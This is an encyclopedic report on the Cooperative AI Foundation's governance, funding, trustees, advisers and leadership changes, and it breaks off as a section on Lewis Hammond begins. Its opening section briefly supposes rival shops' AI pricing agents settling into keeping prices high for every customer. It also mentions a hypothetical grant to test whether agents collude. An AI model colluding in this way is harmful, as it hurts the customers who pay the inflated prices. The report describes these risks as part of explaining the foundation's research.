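# Who governs and runs the Cooperative AI Foundation: trustees, advisers and leadership, including Lewis Hammond

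## What the foundation is and who decides what

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds and carries out research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. It began in 2021 with a pledge from one Swiss funder, which still supplied almost all of its income in 2024. A board of unpaid trustees governs the charity and is legally responsible for it. Paid staff do the work, and CAIF's website listed nine of them in November 2026.

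Cooperative AI is a young branch of AI research that studies cooperative intelligence. The legal purposes of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) define this as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation, with other AI systems or with people (Charity Commission, *Governing document* page). In its 2024 strategy, CAIF argued that AI systems which are perfectly safe on their own can still do harm through their dealings with each other. For example, if two rival shops each let an AI agent set their prices, both agents may do what their owners want and still settle into keeping prices high for every customer. This is a multi-agent risk, meaning one that arises from the interaction of several systems. In this example the agents cooperate too much, and CAIF wrote in the same strategy that it wants to "control" cooperation between AI systems because some of it might be undesirable.

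The research carries a risk because understanding others well helps an agent deceive them as well as cooperate with them, and being able to bind itself to promises also lets it bind itself to threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore says on its website that it prefers "differential progress", meaning work that advances broadly helpful skills faster than skills that also serve deception or coercion.

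Grants are the largest part of CAIF's work. It received a little over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three, for a total of £657,000, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. That year it also picked 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits only. It held a summer school for 46 junior researchers and a retreat for 38 senior ones, both in Santa Cruz, California. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, it ran a contest in which 197 participants built language-model agents to cooperate in text-based worlds. Its staff spent much of the year on a long report about multi-agent risks, which came out in February 2025.

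It is hard to tell how much good this has done. Cecilia Elena Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, pointed out that many of the funded projects had not finished and that the work takes years to show results, so CAIF mostly reported its activities and its reasons for expecting them to matter. Its outcome figures come largely from surveys of people who attended its events.

### How it began

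The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) first appeared publicly in "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a commentary by Allan Dafoe and colleagues published in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. An early version of CAIF's website described a "forthcoming" charity with five prospective trustees, including Dafoe, and an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

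That funder, a Swiss nonprofit dating from 2019, has since changed its name twice, which makes the records confusing. Most sources give its first name as the Center *for* Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the *Polaris Ventures* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. By March 2025 it was called Macroscopic Ventures. The forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page puts its giving at around $30 million in 2025 and lists its main concerns as conflict involving AI, misuse of AI by malevolent people and the welfare of AI systems. It was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

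The funder and CAIF have supported some of the same work from the start. In September 2021 the funder committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The first entry on CAIF's list of grants is $500,000 for the same laboratory.

The founders incorporated CAIF as a company on 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the commentary. They dropped "Ltd" from the name on 8 July, according to Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation*. The company's members amended its governing document on 17 November 2022, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered CAIF as a charity on 12 December.

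### What the trustees answer for

CAIF is a charitable company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders and pays no dividends. Its members promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes, and have no further liability as members. The company is a legal person, so CAIF itself signs contracts, employs staff and owes money. It files with both the Charity Commission and Companies House (the UK's register of companies), and each board member is both a charity trustee and a company director.

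CAIF's 2024 trustees' report lists the trustees' duties. They must keep accounting records good enough to show the charity's finances, and they must safeguard its assets, which includes taking reasonable steps to prevent and detect fraud. They prepare the annual accounts and may approve them only if satisfied that the accounts give "a true and fair view". They must also judge whether the charity can keep operating. Staff can do most of this work, but the board remains responsible for it. The trustees took no pay and claimed no expenses in 2023 or 2024.

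There are some outside checks. Company law would have excused a company as small as CAIF from an audit, but charity law required one, and the accountants Griffin gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, along with others on financial controls, complaints and serious incidents. It also records that CAIF neither owns nor leases any property. (Its registered office, in Exeter, is Griffin's address.)

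### The scheme of delegation

CAIF's trustees are volunteers and cannot decide everything, so a scheme of delegation sets out which decisions they keep and which they hand to staff. The delegated decisions go to the senior staff on the Executive Team, which in the 2024 report consisted of the Managing Director and the Research Director. The Grantmaking Committee, which includes outside advisers, only makes recommendations. The report describes the division of decisions as follows.

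| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Overall strategic direction | Trustees |
| Appointing the Executive Team and setting its pay | Trustees |
| Main organisational policies | Trustees |
| Spending above £200,000 | Trustees |
| Grants above £50,000 | Trustees, after a committee recommendation |
| Grants below £50,000 | Executive Team, after a committee recommendation |
| Carrying out the strategy; daily management | Executive Team |
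| Pay of other staff | Executive Team, within the pay policy |

Three invented cases show how the limits work.

A university researcher asks for a grant of £40,000. CAIF's staff and outside experts review the application, and the Grantmaking Committee recommends approval or rejection. The Executive Team then decides, because the sum is below £50,000, and the trustees need not vote. (There is a small oddity here. The report describes the committee as advising the trustees, even though the Executive Team has the last word on grants of this size.)

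If the same researcher asks for £120,000, the reviews and recommendation happen in the same way, but the trustees make the final decision. The sum is well under the £200,000 limit for general spending, but grants have their own, lower limit.

The third case is a £250,000 contract with a conference venue. This is not a grant, so the Grantmaking Committee is not involved. The trustees decide because the sum is above £200,000. Such a contract would be very unusual for CAIF, which spent £249,931 on all its events in 2024. The trustees control grants much more closely than other spending. The Executive Team would decide on a more realistic event contract of £120,000, but a grant of the same amount goes to the board.

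The published wording does not cover a grant of exactly £50,000. Trustees decide when a grant "exceeds" that sum, and the Executive Team decides when it is "less than" that sum. The report only summarises the scheme, and the full text may well cover this case.

The summary does not make clear whether the trustees or the Executive Team decide on the PhD fellowships. CAIF recorded £278,142 for them in 2024, or about £35,000 each if it divided the money evenly among the eight fully funded fellows. The Executive Team would decide on fellowships treated as separate awards, but the trustees would decide if they were treated as a single programme, because the total is above £200,000. In practice, the board could approve the programme and the staff could choose the fellows.

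### A lower limit for grants

The £50,000 limit is recent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, which the board approved in June 2024, the Executive Team could decide any grant below £200,000. The rest of the scheme reads the same in both reports, and CAIF gave no reason for the change in either.

Judging by the grants of 2023, the change means that the trustees decide nearly all research grants to universities. CAIF listed nine recipients that year, for a total of £1,811,577. If each sum was a single grant, the Executive Team could decide six of the nine under the old limit, or about 45% of the money. Under the new limit it could have decided only one, a £10,000 award to an individual. The other five, which went to universities such as Cornell and Bonn and ranged from about £110,000 to £194,000, would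 have needed a decision from the board.

Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that CAIF had appointed its first chief executive, to start in October 2026. The job description included managing an executive team, so the 2024 scheme, with its pair of directors, no longer describes the top of the staff. In June 2026 CAIF also opened a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Its partners are the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Google DeepMind and the British research funding agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers awards of up to $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other. CAIF's trustees would decide on awards near those limits if CAIF alone were paying, but the announcement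 does not cover how the partners divide the final decisions.

### Money and staff

CAIF is small, and its spending has been uneven. The figures below come from its trustees' reports for 2023 and 2024.

| | July–December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,423,943 | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
| Spending | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
| Funds at year end | £2,459,138 | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |
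| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first column covers only six months because CAIF moved the end of its financial year from June to December. This accounts for part of the jump in spending between 2022 and 2023. Most of the increase came from grants, which rose from £12,750 in those six months to £1.8 million in the following year.

Grants then fell by 43% in 2024, to £1,028,238, while staff costs more than doubled, from £165,473 to £381,545. Grants' share of spending fell from 77% in 2023 to 59% in 2024. CAIF had hoped to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024, depending on the quality of the proposals. It responded to the fall in grants by narrowing its guidance to applicants and introducing a two-stage application process for 2025.

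Nearly all of CAIF's income has come from its founding funder. CAIF reported £1,948,409 from Polaris Ventures in 2023, 99% of its income for the year, as one instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. A year later it reported a 2024 instalment of $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The two commitments are almost certainly the same one, reported under the funder's old and new names, since the totals match at about $1.27 to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the end of 2023.

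Neither trustees' report connects the $11.4 million to the original $15 million. In November 2026, CAIF's website still gave the funder's commitment as $15 million, which suggests that the four-year sum is part of it and not an addition. This is weak evidence because the same page still called CAIF a "new" charity, so it may have been out of date.

CAIF would be vulnerable if it lost its one main donor, which also has a staff member on CAIF's board. Its savings give it some protection. Its policy is to hold at least three months of general operating costs, or about £150,000 by its own estimate. At the end of 2024 it held 18 times that amount, enough to cover about 19 months of spending, including grants, at that year's rate.

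CAIF has since filed its accounts for the year to 31 December 2025, according to *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a page of Companies House data. The 2024 figures are therefore one set of accounts out of date. The limits of £50,000 and £200,000 come from a report that the trustees approved on 29 July 2025, and they may have changed again.

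## The board of trustees and the outside advisers

In November 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had five trustees: Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the board, Allan Dafoe, Jesse Clifton, Audrey Tang and Thore Graepel. Hadfield and Dafoe have served since the company began in June 2021, and the other three joined in 2025. The board did not change for its first three and a half years, but three of the five founding trustees then left within about fourteen months.

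### The first board

A 2021 version of the Cooperative AI Foundation's website gave the names of the first five trustees but not their jobs.

Allan Dafoe works on AI governance and was first author on the *Nature* commentary that introduced CAIF. He chaired the board until May 2025. By November 2026 he was a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and president of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

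Gillian Hadfield was a law professor at the University of Toronto when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave her one of eight new AI chairs, which carry long-term research funding, according to the legal news outlet Law Times. In May 2022 she gave a CAIF seminar on the foundations of cooperative intelligence. She is now a professor of government and policy and a research professor in computer science at Johns Hopkins University.

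Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, founded the AI company Anthropic with his sister Daniela in May 2021 and became its chief executive, according to the EA Forum's page on the company. CAIF first appeared in public the same month. CAIF's founding funder was one of several investors in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million. Amodei therefore helped govern a charity and ran a company that shared a funder.

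Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist at Microsoft. He founded and chaired the company's Aether Committee, which advises it on the safety and fairness of AI. He also co-founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities and campaigning groups.

Ruairí Donnelly chaired another charity, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), from 7 July 2021 to 3 July 2023, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023. CLR researches how to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. Most of its research is about stopping AI systems from getting into catastrophic conflicts, which is closely related to CAIF's work.

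### Who left and who joined

The dates below come mainly from the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees' report for 2024 and from *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a page of Companies House data on the website Endole.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | CAIF begins as a company with its first board | 5 |
| 1 March 2025 | Amodei leaves | 4 |
| 15 May 2025 | Hadfield succeeds Dafoe as chair; Tang joins | 5 |
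| 6 June 2025 | Donnelly leaves; Clifton joins | 5 |
| 2 October 2025 | Graepel joins | 6 |
| Between November 2025 and May 2026 | Horvitz leaves | 5 |

CAIF did not explain the 2025 departures in its trustees' report. Its list of news posts from February 2025 to February 2026 includes announcements about Tang and Graepel, but none about Clifton, about the new chair, or about anyone who left.

Horvitz's departure is the only change without an exact date. Endole still listed him as a director on 2 November 2025. By 3 May 2026 he was missing from OpenCharities' copy of the charity register, which lists the present five trustees. CAIF's website still listed him that month but had dropped him by 24 November. The register is the better guide, because charities are legally required to keep their entries up to date. The website may also be missing a very recent change to the board, since in late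 November it did not yet list the chief executive who was due to start in October.

In the 2024 report, CAIF had planned to find at least one new trustee in 2025 to "broaden the range of experience" on the board. It also admitted it had no process for inducting or training trustees, and promised to have one before any new trustee started. Hadfield signed that report on 29 July 2025, when Tang and Clifton were already on the board, so either the wording was out of date or CAIF had not kept its promise.

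Audrey Tang (Feng Tang in the registers) was Taiwan's first digital minister, from 2016 to 2024, and is now its cyber ambassador. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, pointed to Tang's part in building Join.gov.tw, a website where Taiwanese citizens can take part in government decisions. The site led to better tax software and changes to cancer treatment rules. They expected Tang to help connect CAIF's academic research with practical uses, and to guide research on how technology can help people work together across social differences. Tang is the only one of the five trustees with a career in government, and so is the clearest example of the broader experience CAIF wanted.

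Thore Graepel, who came from the technical side of the field, co-wrote two of the papers that launched cooperative AI and had worked on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, also mentioned his research on data privacy, his time on the board of the Partnership on AI and his work at Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells. He had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", the world after AI can match people at most mental work. He also holds a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London. CAIF valued his experience because AI agents were starting to deal with each other in the real world.

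Jesse Clifton had ties to CAIF for years before he became a trustee. When he gave a seminar in March 2022, CAIF listed his affiliations as CLR, North Carolina State University and CAIF itself. He was a lead researcher at CLR until August 2023 and then became its executive director. In a paper from that year, he, CAIF's Lewis Hammond and others tested how well language models cooperate in a version of the board game Diplomacy. By November 2026 he was a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's founding funder. CAIF's website does not give the date he started that job, so it is unclear whether he already worked for the funder when he became a trustee.

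### The advisers

CAIF also lists seven advisers, who are researchers with no vote on the board and no legal responsibility for the charity. The positions below are those listed on its website in November 2026.

| Adviser | Field | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Leibo | Multi-agent learning and social dilemmas | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Noam Brown | AI for games such as poker and Diplomacy; reasoning in language models | Researcher, OpenAI |
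| Jakob Foerster | Multi-agent learning | Associate professor, University of Oxford |
| Edward Hughes | Cultural evolution among AI agents | Chief scientist, Inherent |
| Kate Larson | Multi-agent systems and game theory | Professor, University of Waterloo |
| Natasha Jaques | Social learning, among AI agents and from people | Assistant professor, University of Washington; senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
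| Vincent Conitzer | Game theory and AI | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University and at the University of Oxford |

Most of the seven advisers work on multi-agent learning, social dilemmas or both. Multi-agent learning is the study of AI systems that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each has to adapt to others that are also changing. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each would do better still by leaving the cooperating to others. None of the advisers is mainly a lawyer or a policy specialist, and the board has more experience in law and policy.

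No source links any of these seven advisers to the Grantmaking Committee. CAIF wrote in its 2024 report that the committee includes "external advisors" and that senior researchers had reviewed applications as volunteers, but it did not name the people in either group. Some of the seven may well have served on the committee or reviewed applications.

Two advisers work at universities that CAIF has funded. Conitzer leads the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that received the first grant on CAIF's list, and the 2024 accounts include £233,416 for the University of Washington, where Jaques teaches. This is not evidence of favouritism. The accounts do not name the University of Washington researcher who received the money, and CAIF's website does not show when either adviser took on the role. The field is also so small that it would be hard to find seven good advisers whose universities never apply for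 grants.

### How independent the board is

Trustees must act in the charity's interest, even when their employers would prefer something else. Outsiders cannot see whether they do, but they can look at whom the trustees work for and which rules and checks apply to them.

The clearest tie is to the funder, because Clifton works for the organisation that has provided nearly all of CAIF's income. He has only one of the board's five votes, but the other trustees know that CAIF would struggle without his employer's money.

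Two of the trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, work for Google DeepMind. So do two of the seven advisers, Leibo and Jaques, though Jaques also has a university post. Another adviser, Brown, works for OpenAI. In 2021 the board included people from Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google DeepMind is now the only AI company with employees on it. Google DeepMind is also one of CAIF's partners in the $10 million research fund of 2026. Three of the five trustees, all but Hadfield and Tang, work for either the main funder or Google DeepMind.

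The links with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are less obvious and go back to CAIF's beginning. Donnelly chaired CLR for two years while serving as a CAIF trustee. Clifton ran CLR and, according to its *Team* page, was on its board in November 2026. Hammond was a summer fellow there in 2021. Amrit Sidhu-Brar, CAIF's company secretary until 21 November 2022 according to Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation*, worked in CLR's operations team for four years. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR and later co-founded and co-led the funder Macroscopic Ventures. In its 2023 accounts, CLR described an "affiliation" with the funder, which gave CLR money and had taken its advice on grants.

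This may only reflect how few people worked on conflict between AI systems in 2021, but CAIF, CLR and the funder have shared people, money and ideas for years. If they all think a line of research is important, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations would be.

The trustees are unpaid, so none of them has a CAIF salary to lose by speaking up, but this does not remove interests that come from their other jobs. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page lists two relevant CAIF policies, one on "conflicting interests" in general and one for trustees in particular, but does not include their text. Such policies usually require people to declare an interest and stay out of the decision. Company law also requires directors to tell the other directors about any interest they have in a deal the company is considering.

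### What the related-party statement covers

CAIF stated in its 2024 accounts that it had no related-party transactions during the year and that, at year-end, it and its related parties owed each other nothing. This is much narrower than a statement that it had no conflicts of interest.

In UK charity accounts, related parties are broadly the trustees and senior managers, their close families, organisations that these people control, and anyone who controls the charity. Charities disclose transactions with related parties, such as a consultancy contract with a trustee's spouse, to show readers where money may have moved on special terms. An organisation is not a related party merely because it employs one of the charity's trustees.

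The statement therefore does not rule out many ordinary professional ties. CAIF received money from Macroscopic Ventures in 2024 and still reported no related-party transactions, so it evidently did not count its main funder as a related party. It also did not have to mention a trustee's job at an AI company unless money changed hands in a way the rules cover.

CLR disclosed more in its accounts. For 2023, it reported £1,631,234 in donations and grants from related parties, more than half of its income. It did not name the donors in that note, so it is unclear whether CAIF's funder was among them.

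The auditor, Griffin, wrote that its procedures covered the "completeness of related party transactions", and the statement is part of the accounts on which it gave a clean opinion. The list of grants for 2024 also fits the statement. Apart from the PhD fellowships, the money went to universities such as Harvard and Michigan and to a few small organisations, none of them a known employer of anyone then on the board. An audit tests whether accounts are accurate, so Griffin had no reason to ask whether the trustees chose the best grants.

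The statement also covers only the period up to the end of 2024, before Clifton, Tang and Graepel joined. The 2025 accounts are the first that could report a transaction involving any of them as a trustee.

### Should funders and laboratory staff be on the board?

There is a good case for having trustees from AI laboratories and from CAIF's funder. One of CAIF's aims in its 2024 strategy was to get its ideas into the work of the top AI laboratories, and this is easier with trustees who know what a laboratory is building and whom to ask about it. Much of the expertise in the field is also in these companies. Graepel helped to start the field, and a rule against laboratory staff would have excluded him. A trustee from the funder can monitor closely how CAIF spends the money and warn the board early if support is likely to fall.

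Such boards are not unusual either. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page lists directors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and from the Ford Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison is imperfect because the Partnership on AI exists to work with companies, while CAIF mainly gives grants.

One argument against having a Google DeepMind employee as a trustee is that CAIF pays for research into the dangers of interacting AI agents, and Google DeepMind builds such agents. Even an honest trustee who works there could find worries about the company's own systems less pressing than an outsider would. Trustees may also hesitate to argue for a strategy that the funder dislikes when the funder's employee is present, and neither effect would show up in the accounts.

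If, for example, a university team asked CAIF for £150,000 to test whether Google DeepMind's agents collude when they bid against each other, the grant would be large enough to go to the trustees. Dafoe and Graepel would have an obvious interest to declare, and under a typical policy they would leave the room. Hadfield, Tang and Clifton could then decide, if CAIF's rules allow three trustees to take a valid vote.

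Conflicts of interest get harder to handle if the team wants to test Anthropic's agents. Dafoe and Graepel work for a competitor, which might gain from an embarrassing result. Clifton's employer was an early investor in Anthropic. The EA Forum lists this among the funder's past investments, and it is not clear whether it still holds the shares. Only Hadfield and Tang would have no known connection to either company through their jobs, and a board cannot easily exclude three of its five members whenever an application concerns a large AI company. It would probably have to accept some interests as too remote to matter, and reasonable people would disagree about which ones.

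No source documents a case in which a CAIF trustee's outside job affected a decision. The best evidence either way would be a register of the trustees' interests and a record of who stayed out of which votes. ARIA, another partner in the $10 million fund, publishes such a register for its own board. ARIA's *Register of interests* (2026) shows, for example, that one director chairs a Japanese investment trust and another advises the AI company AI21.

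## Day-to-day management, from an acting director to the first chief executive

As acting executive director, Lewis Hammond managed the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in its early years. From November 2023 he led it jointly with a managing director, David Norman, who left sometime after October 2025. In September 2026 CAIF announced its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who was due to start in October. No source names the person in charge between Norman's departure and her arrival.

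| Period | Who managed CAIF |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Hammond, as acting executive director |
| After July 2022, until May 2023 | Hammond, with a chief operating officer |
| May to November 2023 | Hammond, without a chief operating officer |
| November 2023 until after 30 October 2025 | Norman and Hammond jointly |
| Norman's departure to October 2026 | Unknown |
| From October 2026 | Goebelbecker, as chief executive |

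### An acting director looks for help

Hammond joined CAIF in January 2022, according to *Lewis Hammond*, his page on The Org, a website of staff charts. CAIF had been a company for six months by then, and it is unclear who managed it before that. An early version of his EA Forum profile, *Lewis Hammond*, gives his title as acting executive director, and a later version gives it as research director. CAIF never appointed a permanent executive director and eventually split the leadership between two people.

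CAIF first tried to get Hammond some help by searching for a chief operating officer. In June 2022 he posted *Refer the Cooperative AI Foundation's New COO, Receive $5000* on the forum, offering the reward to whoever first suggested the person CAIF hired, and $250 for a useful new way of advertising the job. CAIF had $15 million in backing but was "currently lacking operational capacity", and the role was its top hiring priority. Hammond argued that many of the best candidates were not looking for a new job, and that $5,000 was well below a recruitment agency's usual fee. Jesse Clifton, who became a trustee three years later, read a draft of the post.

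The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) advertised for a Chief Operating Officer to work remotely or in Oxford or London. It moved the deadline from 23 June to 10 July 2022 without giving a reason, though it may have wanted more good applicants.

CAIF did fill the post of chief operating officer. In its 2023 trustees' report, it recorded that the chief operating officer had left in May of that year, but it gave no name or reason. Applications had closed the previous July, so this person held the job for ten months at most. Hammond then had no chief operating officer or managing director for about six months, during which CAIF held a retreat for around 30 leading researchers. A people and operations manager, who had started in March, gave him some help with administration.

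### Two directors in charge

CAIF used the vacancy to reorganise. It recruited Norman as managing director, made Hammond research director and called the pair its Executive Team. CAIF's reports do not cover Norman's earlier career.

In its 2023 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wrote that its two directors worked with the trustees on priorities and the budget, oversaw its activities, managed its finances and risks, and represented it to outsiders. CAIF assigned all of these duties to both directors and published no division of duties between them. In its 2024 report, it again wrote that they "jointly lead" the staff.

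Their titles suggest that Norman managed the organisation and Hammond the research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) provides a little evidence for this, since in it Norman gave the official account of an event at which Hammond taught students how to do effective research. But the division cannot have been strict, because both men signed the announcements of new trustees, and The Org describes Hammond as co-leading grantmaking and strategy as well as research.

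Joint leadership makes sense for a small research funder, which needs both technical judgment and the ability to run a payroll, and may not find them in one person. But it leaves nobody with the final say. Suppose Norman had wanted to spend £40,000 on another workshop and Hammond had wanted to spend it on a research grant. The Executive Team could approve either, and neither director outranked the other. They would have had to agree or take the question to the trustees, who had delegated such decisions so that they wouldn't have to deal with them.

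CAIF grew under the two directors. It averaged five employees in 2023. In 2024 it hired a grants and events officer and a policy and partnerships manager, and it planned to add a communications officer and two research analysts in 2025. A version of its website from October 2025 or later lists eleven staff, including a communications officer and three research analysts.

### The gap after Norman

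The last dated evidence that Norman held his post is from 30 October 2025, when he and Hammond announced Graepel's appointment. By November 2026, Norman was no longer on CAIF's staff list. CAIF's *Blog* lists posts up to 9 September 2026, and none of the titles mentions his departure or an interim manager.

Norman had probably left by September 2026. In that month's announcement of the new chief executive, the chair, Gillian Hadfield, said Goebelbecker would work with Hammond but did not mention Norman. By April, CAIF was also advertising for a chief executive who would take on most of a managing director's work. Neither fact proves that Norman had left, and the gap before October 2026 could have lasted from almost no time to nearly a year.

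Hammond is the most likely person to have managed CAIF during any gap, because he was the other member of the Executive Team and had done the job before. CAIF could also have divided the work among several staff or given it to a trustee. The gap matters because CAIF may have had no managing director when it opened its $10 million joint fund in June 2026.

### The job of chief executive

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) sought someone to shape its direction "over the next five years". CAIF explained that AI had advanced quickly since 2021 and that it now expected advanced agents to become part of society much sooner. Its activities, research priorities and "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might therefore have to change. This is a big change in outlook from the older version of its website, which gave priority to improvements over the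 next 10 to 20 years or longer.

The chief executive has more authority than either director had. One person now has overall responsibility for CAIF's effectiveness, use of money and compliance with charity law, and reports to the board on performance, finances and the main risks. The chief executive also manages an executive team. The previous Executive Team consisted only of Norman and Hammond. The job description does not list the new team's members, but Hammond presumably now reports to Goebelbecker instead of sharing the top job.

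Fundraising is also a more explicit part of the role. CAIF wanted its chief executive to build "a diversified funding base", which would reduce its dependence on Macroscopic Ventures. The trustees still have a large influence on strategy, because the chief executive is expected to develop a vision with them and then deliver it.

CAIF ran this search more formally than the one in 2022. It used a recruitment firm, SCHC Advisors, and set a deadline of 27 April 2026. Candidates had to send a CV and a letter of up to two pages explaining how they had come to understand cooperative AI. After a screening interview, they were to meet trustees one after another, present their vision for CAIF, and finally meet the full board. CAIF works entirely remotely, with staff in the UK, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, but it expected to appoint someone in the UK.

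### Brigit Goebelbecker

CAIF announced Goebelbecker's appointment on 8 September 2026, more than four months after the deadline. She was then strategy principal at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. According to Fernández Ashman, she had spent two years there working with the executive team as the institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She helped develop its priorities and an organisational structure to deliver them.

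Her earlier work included road safety in East Africa and a cybersecurity programme for New York City. She co-founded and chaired Second Day, a nonprofit that helps people enter social-impact work. She studied cultural studies and economic development at Georgetown University, and later took master's degrees in public policy and business at Oxford.

The table compares her record, as CAIF announced it, with the main qualifications in the job description.

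| Qualification | Goebelbecker's record in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Strategic leadership | Two years of strategy work with AISI's executive team |
| Building and managing a team | Helped AISI organise itself as it grew; co-founded a nonprofit |
| Managing boards and budgets, ideally in a UK charity | Chaired Second Day; no mention of a UK charity |
| Securing funding | Helped launch a public-private programme of over $100 million; no mention of raising the money |
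| A well-developed understanding of cooperative AI | Two years at an AI institute; no mention of work on cooperative AI |

The match is closest on strategy and building organisations. It is least clear on cooperative AI, which is surprising because CAIF had asked for "a strong link" to the field. But the announcement is only a few paragraphs long, and the trustees would have seen her letter and heard her plans. They may also have decided that Hammond and his colleagues could supply the technical knowledge.

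Hadfield argued that more powerful AI had made cooperation "with and for humans" more urgent, and that CAIF should now "accelerate and scale its efforts". This emphasis on growth fits the choice of Goebelbecker, who had helped another AI organisation grow quickly. Hadfield was "very confident" that Goebelbecker would put CAIF on a solid path to achieving its mission.

In 2023 CAIF advised on preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit and, by its own account, formed good connections with AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. CAIF hoped to contribute research on how to test AI systems' ability to cooperate. It is not clear whether Goebelbecker dealt with CAIF while she worked at AISI.

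Neither she nor CAIF appears to have published anything about her plans since October. CAIF's homepage lists a seminar on 5 November 2026 but has no statement from her. The staff list still did not include her in late November, so there is no public confirmation that she started on time.

### The other senior staff

CAIF lost much of its senior management in about a year. Three people on the older staff list had "director" in their titles: Norman, Hammond and Cecilia Elena Tilli, the associate director for research and grants. By November 2026, only Hammond of the three was still on the staff. CAIF listed Tilli as an affiliate who worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

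Tilli introduced CAIF's first impact report in March 2025. At that year's summer school, she taught a method for analysing how well AI agents can cooperate and how inclined they are to do so. Norman called these questions top research priorities for CAIF. CAIF has not announced who took over Tilli's work on grants.

Michelle Virgo, the people and operations manager, provides the most continuity apart from Hammond. She joined in March 2023, according to The Org's *Michelle Virgo*. Since 2011 she had been a director of the Plymouth Social Enterprise Network, which supports businesses with a social purpose. CAIF counted her among its three key managers in 2023 and 2024, although she was not on the Executive Team.

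Goda Mockutė works on programmes. The older staff list names her as community manager, and the Foresight Institute's *Goda Mockute* gives her title as programme manager. She has a master's degree in social data science from Oxford.

Marta Bieńkiewicz is the policy and partnerships manager. She is also an affiliate of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Marta Bieńkiewicz*. In September 2026 she, Hammond and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution spoke at a CAIF seminar on governing AI agents that interact.

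William Anderson holds the newer post of research strategist. In August 2026 he wrote for CAIF about recent multi-agent safety incidents, including one at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and what they meant for research. Natàlia Fernández Ashman, the communications officer, previously worked in product marketing and for a technology events agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Natàlia Fernández Ashman*.

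### Executive pay

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that its three key managers (Hammond, Norman and Virgo) cost £192,898 in 2024, including employer pension contributions. The figure for 2023 was £122,372, but Norman worked for at most the last two months of that year, and Virgo started in March.

One employee, whom CAIF did not name, earned between £90,001 and £100,000 in 2024, excluding employer pension contributions. Nobody else earned more than £60,000. The employee was probably one of the three key managers. If so, the other two together cost less than £103,000, including pensions. Some of the managers may have worked part-time.

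CAIF advertised the chief executive's job at £90,000 to £140,000, depending on the candidate's skills and local cost of living, with a 5% pension contribution and 33 days of holiday. Its best-paid employee earned about £90,000 in 2024, and £140,000 equals 37% of what CAIF spent on all its staff that year.

CAIF has not published Goebelbecker's actual salary. Its accounts show pay bands only for employees who earn more than £60,000 a year, and three months' pay in 2026 would be well below that even at the top of the range. The accounts for 2027 will probably be the first to show roughly what she earns.

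## Lewis Hammond's background, role and research

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems that serve different people interact. His largest work for CAIF is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors. He has also done more mathematical research, including a paper on how people can lose out even when their AI agents serve them faithfully.

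### Education and affiliations

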